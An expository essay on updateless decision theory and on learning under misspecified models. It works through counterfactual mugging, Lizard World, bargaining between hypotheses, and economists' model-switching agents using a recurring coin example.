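*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski's 2024 essay, repeats the mugging to illustrate how much an agent can lose by keeping its weights fixed. Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that the agent would pay. The essay assumes that money has constant value and that the agent discounts later weeks, which keeps the totals finite.

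An updateless agent that finds one payment worthwhile will find them all worthwhile, because each week adds the same favourable term to the value of the policy of paying. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that it has known since the first week did not occur. Demski expects many readers to be willing to pay at first but to feel foolish by then.

Several readers did not share the intuition behind the example. One expected to live another 50 years and was content to pay the whole time, which at $100 a week means staking $260,000 against $26 million. Another pointed out that the story hardly differs from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a regular payment. Demski accepted that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

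A variant of the mugging replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. Before the agent computes the digit, it may reasonably give each value a probability of one half. Afterwards it knows that the other value was never possible, but an agent that is also updateless about arithmetic keeps paying to benefit a world in which π is different. One reader who would pay in every coin case leaned towards refusing here, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent with everything else. The constructed example is more like the π case than the original mugging, because the agent knows that Omega's coin was fair and might have landed heads, whereas the coin it flips for the predictor never had a 0.25 chance of heads.

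### Lizard World

The repeated mugging assumes that the agent's prior is right about Omega and the coin. A real agent has to learn what situation it is in, so it needs a broad prior that gives some weight to many possible worlds. The usual example is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every computable process and favours those with short descriptions. The essay argues that a broad prior is dangerous for an updateless agent, because the strange worlds in it keep their weight even after the agent has learned that it doesn't live in them.

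Suppose the prior gives probability one half to Earth, where Omega runs the mugging, and one half to Lizard World. The lizards there value updating for its own sake and reward an agent if its policy matches what an updater would do everywhere else. Under this prior, the policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. If the lizards' reward is more than $4,950, the policy of refusing is worth more, so the agent refuses Omega on Earth, even though it has seen that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard.

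If Lizard World is less probable, the lizards only have to offer a larger reward. At a prior probability of one in a million, they must offer about $4.95 billion. An agent that updates drops its weight on Lizard World to zero, or close to it, as soon as it sees streets and people, but the updateless agent keeps that weight at one in a million throughout its life.

This idea appeared in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, where a reader proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose an agent is about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Under the prior, refusing Omega is worth $10,000 × p and paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), so the agent should pay only if p is below 0.33. (One reader got 9/29, or 0.31, by counting the payment as $1,000.) Others replied that No-mega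 is no longer possible once Omega has appeared, but that reply relies on updating. No-mega rewards the agent for what it would do if it met Omega, so the agent's choice on meeting Omega still affects its expected payoff under the prior.

The discussion under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes three objections to Lizard World. One is that the imaginary worlds should cancel out. For every world that rewards a behaviour there may be another that punishes it, and the agent can ignore both unless its prior favours one side. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything cancels. When rewards are very large, a slight imbalance is enough to change the agent's policy. If lizards have a probability of one in a million, anti-lizards have nine tenths of that, and each side offers $100 billion, the difference adds $10,000 to the expected value of refusing, about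 twice what Omega's offer is worth.

Another objection is that updaters have the same problem. An updater might believe that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward people after death for not eating apples. Nothing it observes in life counts against this, so it may avoid apples until it dies. Demski accepts that a broad prior contains such hypotheses, but thinks the problem is significantly worse for updateless agents. The apple hypothesis keeps its weight only if it predicts everything the updater sees as well as its rivals do. If it begins to predict badly, it loses weight at the rate Berk's theorem describes. Lizard World keeps its influence on an updateless agent even though it predicts none of what the agent sees.

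A third reply appeals to limited computing power. An agent with finite resources would do better to think about probable worlds that are easy to analyse than about lizards. This would explain why a real agent might never get round to obeying the lizards, but the explanation requires the agent to depart from its prior.

### Learning what to value

Lizards create cross-branch payoffs by rewarding behaviour in other worlds, but an agent's own goals can create them too. In an example from the discussion, an updateless agent does not know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. It gives each possibility a prior probability of one half and will learn which is true before it acts. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 if puppies are valuable.

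If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, the best policy is to make whatever turns out to be valuable, and the agent learns as an updater would. Demski introduces "nosy neighbours", hypotheses on which the agent also cares about what it would make in the other world. Under a nosy hypothesis that rainbows are valuable, the rainbows the agent would have made in the puppy world also count.

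| Policy | Expected value if only the agent's own world counts | Expected value if both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever is not valuable | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the agent makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. One reader doubted that such hypotheses make sense, since they amount to valuing paperclips in a world where one doesn't value paperclips. Demski answered that they are mathematically well defined. For instance, a hypothesis may assign value to facts of arithmetic, some of which describe computations that simulate the other world. He added that his argument doesn't need the hypotheses to be sensible, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that the agent can't get rid of without learning.

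### Is a prior reason a good reason?

In the essay, Demski argues with an imaginary interlocutor who defends fixed weights. Applied to the fair coin and the predictor, the defence has four steps:

1. When the agent chooses its policy, its prior is the best description of the world that it has.
2. By that prior, the paying policy has the highest expected value.
3. An agent that was going to abandon the policy later would want, at the start, to prevent itself from doing so.
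4. An agent that keeps paying therefore makes no mistake, however long it pays.

The arithmetic in the second step is correct. The third step describes dynamic consistency, which counts against the updater. Before the first flip, an updater with odds of 99 to 1 would give up any amount below 0.089 a period for a device that forced it to pay on the right records, if it thought the predictor would take the device into account. An agent that wants to bind its later self is deciding in the wrong way by its own standards.

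Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, as long as payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same expected value. The earlier essay had pointed out that nobody had published such a theorem. A reader there suspected that updateless agents would want to change, because a later self's decision may be correlated with different things than the earlier self's decision. The assumption about outward behaviour rules this out.

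The theorem's expected values all come from the prior, so the theorem holds whether the prior is accurate or absurd. For an agent with a false model set, this is a drawback as well as a benefit. The agent that pays the predictor will never choose to become an updater, even if someone offers to convert it after 1,000 flips.

The critic attacks the first step. In the essay's words, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'." Paying looks wise in counterfactual mugging partly because the story guarantees that the coin is fair. The essay argues that every such problem contains a similar guarantee, since whoever writes it assumes that the prior describes the situation correctly. The constructed example has no such guarantee. The agent has a reason to pay only because it gave 0.99 to a false hypothesis, and an agent whose model set leaves out the truth has no assurance that its other branches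 could ever have happened.

The defender can answer that an agent has nothing better than its own prior to go by. The interlocutor cites Levinstein for the claim that an agent that values beliefs by the decisions they lead to will usually rate its own highest. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replies that this holds only when the agent can write out the alternative beliefs in full. Alice can consistently think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers if he has seen more, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs.

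That reply is weaker than it looks against an agent that pays the predictor. The agent can agree that an updater's beliefs after 1,000 flips are more accurate than its prior, and it uses those beliefs for the tickets. Its policy would still be to pay, because the payment buys a reward in the branch where the chance of heads is 0.25, and the agent uses its prior to decide how much that branch matters. The payment is not a bet that this coin has a 0.25 chance of heads. To show that the agent is mistaken, the critic must show that the prior was wrong as a measure of how much each branch matters, not only that later beliefs predict better.

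The essay accepts this burden. It argues that we need a standard for which priors are correct, and tentatively proposes one. A coin counts as fair if the agent can naturally see the toss as part of a sequence in which heads come up about half the time, with no further pattern the agent could exploit. By that standard, a prior that puts a weight of 0.99 on a chance of 0.25 is right if about 99 in 100 comparable coins have that chance. The standard doesn't settle the prior for a coin that has no comparable coins, and people can disagree about which coins are comparable.

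An agent that fixes its weights must also choose when to fix them. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (MBlume, 2009) replaces Omega's toss with an urn that holds a red or a blue marble. Omega gives 1,000 units of utility in one case and asks for 1,000 in the other, so the decision depends on which colour is more probable. The agent has studied the question for years, and its estimate has gone up and down, so it needs to know which estimate to use. A commenter answered that what Omega reveals about the marble doesn't count, but found it hard to say exactly which earlier information does. In the coin example, the date can determine whether the agent ever pays. On a typical path, an agent that fixed its weights after 18 flips would have odds of 10.7 to 1 on 0.25 and would pay for ever. If it had fixed them after 20 flips, its odds would have been 8.4 to 1 and it would never have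 paid.

The essay's own argument for sometimes updating is about designing an AI system. Suppose the designers know what goals to give it but can't tell which of two priors represents their own beliefs, and acting on the wrong one would be a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. They would want the system to find out which prior is theirs and use it, instead of giving weight to both for ever. One reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. If one envelope holds $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation shows which is which, the best policy is to do the computation and open the right envelope. Demski replied that with nosy neighbours, finding out and responding is no longer the best policy.

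Another reader thought the problem was more general. A predictor could punish an agent for updating on anything, including which prior it endorses, so no kind of update is safe in every possible world. To get clean results, Demski was willing to assume that such predictors don't exist, as long as the resulting theory still worked tolerably well if they did.

The critic has the stronger case when the model set is false, because evidence limits how long an updater can keep giving weight to a badly fitting hypothesis, while nothing limits this for the updateless agent when payoffs cross branches. An updater can still lose money on every flip, as with the 55-cent tickets. The defender's case is strongest where the prior is roughly right about how often each branch occurs, because there the updater forgoes gains such as the $4,950 that Omega's offer is worth before the toss.

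### How often payoffs cross branches

Milder versions of the mugging can happen without Omega. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a lottery with two tickets left at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Bob asks for his $100 back. He might not have given you the winnings if he had thought you wouldn't repay him. Any bet without enforcement has a similar structure, because people will bet only with those who would pay if they lost. Deterrence also has this structure. Demski and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction, in which retaliating leaves you worse off in the history where an attack comes, but being willing to retaliate prevents the attack in another history.

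Most of these cases don't clearly distinguish the agents. An updater also repays Bob, because they are friends and he may do it again. The updateless agent behaves differently only where there is no reputation, repetition or enforcement, but someone can still predict what it would do. The predictions needn't be perfect. If Omega were right only 60 per cent of the time, a policy of paying would raise the chance of receiving the $10,000 after heads from 0.4 to 0.6. Before the toss, that increase is worth $1,000 in expectation, and the policy's expected cost is $50.

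The behaviour of an agent with a broad prior doesn't depend only on how often real predictors occur. Lizard World changes the agent's behaviour without existing, and the size of the effect depends on how much weight the prior gives to worlds with cross-branch payoffs and how large those payoffs are. One reader thought that only a narrow set of worlds could really influence an updateless agent, such as those containing people on the same planet who face similar decisions. Demski concedes that repeated muggings or lizards are possible, but suspects that a limited agent can believe in only finitely many links between its choices and other branches at any one time, which might limit the problem. Nobody in these discussions estimates how much of a realistic prior worlds with cross-branch payoffs would take up.

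An agent can't rationally explore if trying something new might destroy it, so theories of learning often assume that there are no such deadly traps, although the real world has some. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests studying updateless agents under a similar assumption, that no branch can stay entangled with another forever.

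## Ways to let a fixed prior or a wrong model be revised

The updateless agent that pays the predictor forever has two faults: it never changes the weights on its models, and its set of models leaves out the fair coin. An agent that updates has only the second fault. Decision theorists have worked mainly on the weights, and economists mainly on the set of models.

### A prior that lags behind the evidence

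*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes two conditions on how an updateless agent should learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what Bayes' rule would turn it into after n observations.

- Learning-UDT (UDT stands for updateless decision theory): for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected value under Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent acts updatelessly from the prior it would have after f(t) observations, where f(t) increases without bound.

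Learning-UDT requires the agent's decisions to eventually be best under P₀ and under every later prior. When Omega reuses one coin toss every week, paying every time is best under P₀, but refusing is best under any prior that includes the result of the toss. No behaviour satisfies both, so Learning-UDT restricts which priors and problems are allowed. Demski leaves open whether a prior broad enough to learn about arbitrary problems can meet this requirement.

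An agent can always satisfy Eventual Learning, because the condition changes how it decides. Suppose its prior lags 52 weeks behind the evidence. If Omega's single coin lands tails, the agent pays $100 a week for 52 weeks, until the toss enters its prior, for a total of $5,200. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted that the agent would pay for 52 weeks on tails, and given it $520,000.

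If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the same agent pays every time tails comes up, because that week's toss is always too recent to be in its prior and it still weighs heads and tails evenly. Half the coins do land heads, so it earns $4,950 a week on average, while an updater earns nothing. The lagging agent also learns from the older coins. If only one in 200 of them had landed heads, paying would lose about $50 a week, and the agent would eventually refuse.

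The definition of Eventual Learning doesn't specify how long the lag should be, so an ordinary updater, which has no lag, satisfies it. Demski has slower learning in mind. He doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a norm, and uses it mainly to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad.

A lag in updating the prior can lose money, as with the predictor that demands payment on the records favouring 0.6. An agent that compares the policies with fully updated odds stops paying after about 19 flips, while one whose prior contains only the first tenth of the flips so far keeps paying for about 190. Neither gets a reward. A longer lag only makes the mistake more expensive here, whereas with Omega's fresh coins any lag that leaves out the current toss is enough.

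### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski sketches another way to limit the payments, suggested by Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. It treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties with different interests who bargain over a policy. The agreed policy still maximises expected value under some fixed set of weights, but the bargain sets those weights, so the two sides of a fair coin need not each get a weight of one half.

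In Demski's toy calculation, Omega will ask for $100 five times over the same coin flip, and the agent has $500. If the agent pays k times, it ends with 500 + 10,000k dollars in the heads branch and 500 − 100k in the tails branch. The Nash bargaining solution picks the k that maximises the product of these amounts, if each branch would end with nothing without an agreement. Two payments give 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million, three give 6.10 million, and five give zero. The agent therefore pays twice, while an expected-value maximiser would pay all five times. After two payments, a dollar in the poorer branch has about 68 times the weight of a dollar in the richer one.

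The result depends on that assumption about failure. If each branch kept its $500 without an agreement, the tails branch could only lose by paying, so it would refuse from the start. Demski acknowledges that the paying branch gets nothing in return, and imagines a larger bargain that compensates it. He also wonders whether a fair bargain would give little to "greedy" hypotheses such as Lizard World, which make demands on many other branches. Nobody has worked out a full version.

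With the predictor, the paying policy gains 0.1 a period under the hypothesis 0.25 and loses 1 under the hypothesis 0.6. If the payoff without an agreement is zero under both, the bargain rules out paying because it is worse than no agreement under 0.6. The agent therefore never pays, although its prior favours 0.25 by 99 to 1. This is the right decision for the fair coin, but for an unrelated reason, since the bargain does not include the fair coin.

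### The cost of changing the weights

The bargained weights are fixed at the start, so an agent that uses them has no reason to abandon its plan later. An agent with a lagging prior does have a reason, so it is not dynamically consistent. Before Omega tosses its single coin, the agent foresees that it will stop after 52 weeks. Like the updater facing the predictor, it would pay for a device that forced it to continue, in this case nearly $4,950 for each further week. It therefore has an incentive to bind itself before the evidence changes its prior.

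In 2024 Demski had an imaginary interlocutor raise this objection. He replied that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents endorse their own design either, and he guessed that one with a broad prior would modify itself out of ignorance. The theorem that he, Hsia and Rapoport proved a year later weakens this reply, so the argument about self-modification favours fixed weights. But the case for letting the weights change rests on the fact that the theorem also holds for absurd priors.

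Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the conflict between committing in advance and learning from new information is unavoidable. An agent might one day face a counterfactual mugging that depends on the trillionth digit of π, and its current prior implies that it will do better there if its choice doesn't depend on the digit. But the digit may also be useful in situations the agent can't foresee, where it would do better if its choices did depend on it. The agent can't avoid the conflict by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on the facts. For each fact, an agent that commits to ignoring it gives up the benefits of learning from it, and agents with different priors will choose to ignore different facts.

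Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight. A driver who commits to driving straight may frighten the other into swerving. If both reason this way, they crash, and each has a motive to commit before thinking further, when they know least.

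### Possibilities the agent hadn't thought of

An agent that commits to a plan early may not have thought of every possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call an updateless agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent adopts a new prior over everything it can now conceive of, the one it now thinks it should have had at the start. It then follows the best policy under that prior among those that fit what it has already done.

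They illustrate this with the game of Chicken. Alice faces a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and nothing if the predictor swerves. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that she will dare no matter what it does, so she commits to daring. The predictor then dares. It now occurs to her that some predictors are crazy and dare regardless of her policy.

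If Alice thinks she should have given crazy predictors a prior probability of p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when dared is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. If she splits her prior evenly between the two kinds of predictor, she swerves. If she settles on 0.05, she dares and crashes, even though only a crazy predictor would have dared against her policy. Seeing the predictor dare leads her to add crazy predictors to her prior, but she doesn't then condition on what she saw. An updater would swerve, since the predictor has already moved.

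Open-mindedness can be exploited. An ordinary predictor that foresees Alice's change of mind can dare to make her think of crazy predictors, and she then swerves and loses 1, where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal according to the revised prior, and they prefer optimality. They also list reasons an open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded: a fixed policy may take less computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs that it doesn't now endorse, or others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate and so take its commitments more seriously.

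Their proposal leaves open how to choose the new prior. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged but doesn't determine how much weight the new hypothesis should get. Some philosophers reject even the requirement to keep the ratios fixed, because discovering a possibility may itself be evidence about the old hypotheses. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, observes that the theory of rational credence has a well-developed account of learning from evidence but no satisfactory account of becoming aware of new possibilities.

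### An agent that worries about its models

Open-mindedness can enlarge the model set, but only if the missing hypothesis occurs to the agent. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that suspects its hypotheses are all false without knowing what is missing. It updates its credences by Bayes' rule, but under each hypothesis q it gives an action the value

the minimum over distributions p of [average payoff under p + KL(p ‖ q)/λ].

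The agent evaluates each action as if outcomes followed the distribution p that is worst for it, subject to a penalty on p for departing from q. The penalty shrinks as λ, the agent's level of concern, grows. When λ is near zero, the penalty is so large that the action's value is essentially its expected payoff under q. When λ is very large, the value is essentially the payoff from the worst possible outcome. The agent averages these values over its hypotheses and chooses the action with the highest average for the current round.

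The agent's concern about misspecification, λ, depends on how well its hypotheses have fitted the data. The agent divides the likelihood of the best distribution in a much wider set by the likelihood of its own best hypothesis, then takes the logarithm and divides by the number of observations t. It sets λ to this misfit divided by a constant c. With a coin, the wider set can be all chances of heads, and its best member is the observed share of heads. An agent with the model set {0.25, 0.6} that watches a fair coin can find that its best hypothesis loses about 0.0204 nats a flip.

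After many flips, the agent is practically certain that, among its hypotheses, the correct probability of heads is 0.6. The most it will then pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads is −ln(0.4 + 0.6e^(−λ))/λ.

| How the agent sets its concern | λ in the long run | Highest price it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Too lenient | 0 | 60 cents |
| c = 0.05 | 0.41 | 55 cents |
| c = 0.03 | 0.68 | 52 cents |
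| c = 0.01 | 2.04 | 36 cents |
| Too demanding | Grows without limit | Falls to 0 |

With c = 0.03, the agent declines tickets at 55 cents and buys them at 45, as it would if it knew the coin was fair. With c = 0.01, it also declines the 45-cent tickets, which are worth buying. The agent doesn't know enough about the coin to choose the best c.

The two extremes in the table come from dividing the total misfit by t² or by √t instead of t. The misfit per flip settles at 0.0204, so an agent that divides by t² has a λ of about 0.0204/t, which goes to zero. This lenient agent ends up maximising ordinary expected payoff, and its beliefs settle on the hypotheses that best fit the data from its own actions, as Berk's argument requires. Those are the two conditions for a Berk–Nash equilibrium, so any action it settles on is one. An agent that divides by √t is too demanding. Its λ is 2.04 after 10,000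 flips and 20.4 after a million, by which time it would pay only 4.5 cents for a ticket. Lanzani proves that if such an agent settles on an action whose outcomes its models can't fully explain, that action has the best worst case. He compares the agent with people who believe in the "law of small numbers" and expect short runs of data to match the long-run odds.

Lanzani also gives a reason for the intermediate rule. For any small margin, some c guarantees that the agent's long-run average payoff is at least the worst-case payoff of its safest action, less the margin. The same c guarantees that, if the agent's best hypothesis is nearly true, caution reduces its payoff by almost nothing beyond the losses that an ordinary learner risks when it stops trying other actions. In some decision problems, no rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding in the long run can guarantee both.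 An ordinary updater does not meet the first guarantee, because it loses 5 cents on every 55-cent ticket when it could be sure of losing nothing by declining.

Concern about misspecification helps when the mistaken action is the risky one and makes things worse when it is the safe one. A worker who confuses her average tax rate with her marginal rate works too much, and concern reduces her effort because doubt about the tax rate matters more at higher incomes. Lanzani connects this with findings by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky, in which about 40 per cent of people held beliefs that fit this confusion but 20 per cent fewer acted on them. A buyer who ignores the link between asking prices and values already bids too little, and a low bid looks even better once she distrusts her model.

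The monopolist with prices 2 and 10 gains a little from concern about misspecification. A one-unit shock changes its revenue by 10 at the high price and by only 2 at the low one, so the concern lowers the value of the high price by 50λ and that of the low price by 2λ. With c = 1, the monopolist is indifferent between the prices when it charges the high one about once in 83 rounds instead of once in 36, and it earns 67.4 a round instead of 66.7.

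That monopolist still never settles on one price, and concern about misspecification can produce cycles by itself. In Lanzani's monetary policy example, a central bank's models fit the results of a cautious policy well, so its concern fades and it tries an aggressive one. That makes inflation more variable than the models predict, so the bank becomes concerned again and returns to the cautious policy.

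This agent never adds a hypothesis to its set. It hedges against distributions near the ones it has, but Lanzani suggests reading this as a set of models that widens and narrows with the evidence. He assumes that the agent looks only one round ahead, because the most direct extension to longer horizons can make it dynamically inconsistent. This approach may therefore have the same problem as a lagging prior.

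### Testing a model and replacing it

Cho and Kasa (2014), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study an agent with a list of models, each with coefficients to estimate. In every period the agent tests its current model against the data. If the model passes, the agent re-estimates its coefficients and acts as if the model were true. If the model fails, the agent picks another at random, with a higher probability of choosing those that have forecast better.

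They apply this to Sargent's central bank, which believes that inflation lowers unemployment when in fact only unexpected inflation does. In simulations where the bank has only that model, inflation drifts up to about 5 per cent. Occasionally a run of shocks leads the bank to believe that the trade-off is weak, and inflation collapses to zero before drifting up again.

Cho and Kasa then give the bank a rival model with no trade-off, under which the best inflation target is always zero. A Bayesian bank that starts with even odds and averages the two models ends up trusting the trade-off model. The rival is also false, since it leaves out the effect of unexpected inflation, and the trade-off model adapts better to the data that the bank's own policy produces. A bank that tests its models does better, because the next collapse of inflation makes the trade-off model fail its test, and the bank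 switches to the rival and for practical purposes never switches back.

The rival survives although it is false. Cho and Kasa show that the bank uses one model "almost always" as the steps in which it revises its coefficients get smaller. This dominant model is the one for which the data would have to stray furthest, in KL divergence, from what the model normally generates before the test rejected it. The criterion does not depend directly on a model's truth or payoff. In their other example, the bank is unsure whether to interpret its data in a Keynesian or a classical way, and testing leads it to the wrong model.

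In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), the agent starts with one model and compares it with a rival, instead of testing it alone against the data. Each model has its own prior over its own hypotheses, and a model's likelihood is the average likelihood of its hypotheses, weighted by that prior. The agent switches when the rival's likelihood is more than α times that of the model in use, where α > 1, and it may switch back by the same rule. Between switches it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Switching depends only on how well the models fit the data, whereas in the evolutionary studies models spread according to what their users earn.

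Suppose the agent's model is {0.25, 0.6} with even weights, the rival is a fair coin, and α is 20. With half the flips heads, the ratio grows roughly as 2 × exp(0.0204t), and the agent switches after about 113 flips. An agent that started at 99 to 1 on 0.25 would switch after about 22, because nearly all its weight was on the worse hypothesis. As long as the agent sees every flip, it will eventually switch from a model that misfits the coin to a correct rival, since the ratio grows without limit.

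A wrong model can persist when the agent's actions determine what it sees. If only buyers of a 45-cent ticket see the flip, an agent whose model contains only the probability 0.25 never buys, so it never gets a reason to switch to a rival model. An agent whose model contains only 0.6 buys, sees the flips and switches. Ba finds the same asymmetry among investors, where extreme pessimists stay out of the market and keep their model, while extreme optimists trade and learn.

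Ba proves that a model can survive against every possible rival, given a suitable prior, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium and the agent has a positive chance of eventually taking only that equilibrium's actions. The second condition may fail if, for example, the agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and another, because chance evidence may keep tipping it towards the other.

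The suitable prior is entrenched. If a model gives weight w to the hypotheses that fit the equilibrium perfectly and the rest to hypotheses that fit worse, the ratio against a rival that predicted the same data perfectly from the start settles at 1/w in the rival's favour. With a threshold of 20, the model can therefore outlast that rival only if w is at least one twentieth. A correct model that spreads its prior over a hundred hypotheses has the same disadvantage, which helps to explain why, as Ba emphasises in a later version, simple false models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones.

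The threshold also reduces the chance of abandoning a good model through bad luck. If the model in use predicts the data perfectly, the chance that a given rival ever beats it by a factor of α is at most 1/α, or 5 per cent when α is 20. These chances add up across rivals, and Ba finds that even the true model may not survive an unlimited number of them. The results extend to several rivals if the threshold is high enough for their number.

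Ba applies the theory to the overconfident agents of Heidhues and colleagues and finds that overconfidence is more likely to survive than underconfidence, because only overconfidence leads to actions whose results reinforce it. The monopolist, by contrast, would soon abandon its false demand lines if it kept the true line, 42 − 4 × price, as a rival. Once its sales at a price of 2 have convinced it of 40 − 3 × price, a single round at a price of 10 brings 2 sales instead of the 10 it expected. That result favours the true line by about 32 nats, far beyond any reasonable threshold for switching, so the monopolist would go back to charging 2 and stay there.

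Both kinds of switching depend on which alternatives are on the list. A test like Cho and Kasa's would reject a 0.6 chance of heads for a fair coin, since 500 heads in 1,000 flips is more than six standard deviations below the 600 that 0.6 predicts. But if the only replacement were 0.25, the agent would reject that too, and would go on rejecting each in turn.

### One coin, three tasks

The table below compares the repairs on three tasks. In the first, a seller offers 55-cent tickets on a fair coin. In the second, the predictor makes its demands about the same coin. In the third, Omega runs its mugging with a fresh coin every week. All the agents start with the model set {0.25, 0.6} for the coin in the first two tasks, with odds of 99 to 1 on 0.25, and they know that Omega's coins are fair. The agents in the last two rows update on every toss and assume that their payments can't affect a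 prediction.

| Agent | 55-cent tickets, long run | The predictor | Omega's fresh coins, average week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless, no repair | Loses 5 cents a flip | Pays for ever | +$4,950 |
| Updateless, prior holds the first tenth of the evidence | Loses 5 cents a flip | Stops after about 190 flips | +$4,950 |
| Open-minded, once it thinks of a fair coin | Breaks even | Depends on its new prior | +$4,950 |
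| Lanzani's agent, c = 0.03 | Breaks even | Never pays | 0 |
| Ba's agent, with a fair coin as the rival | Breaks even | Never pays | 0 |

A lagging prior limits how much an agent loses to the predictor, but the ticket buyer still ends up at 0.6, as Berk's theorem predicts. Concern for misspecification and switching between models both stop the bad bets. However, the agents that use them refuse the predictor only because they update on everything, and for the same reason they also refuse Omega.

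An updateless agent has no reason of its own to adopt either of them. It could follow a policy that tests its model set and then acts as if the coin were fair, but its prior gives a fair coin no weight, so it sees no benefit in doing so. After 1,000 flips with half heads, the policy would decline 55-cent tickets that are a bargain under 0.6. Someone must supply the missing hypothesis, or the agent must think of it.

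Open-mindedness allows for that, and the result then depends on the weight the agent thinks it should have given the fair coin at the start. If it keeps the old ratio of 99 to 1 between the other two hypotheses, it stops paying the predictor when that weight is above about 8.2 per cent. The even split of the flips may have made the agent think of a fair coin, but it isn't supposed to use the flips to set that starting weight. If it settles on 5 per cent, the flips still lead it to treat the coin as fair when it buys tickets, so it stops buying them at 55 cents, but it keeps paying the predictor for ever.
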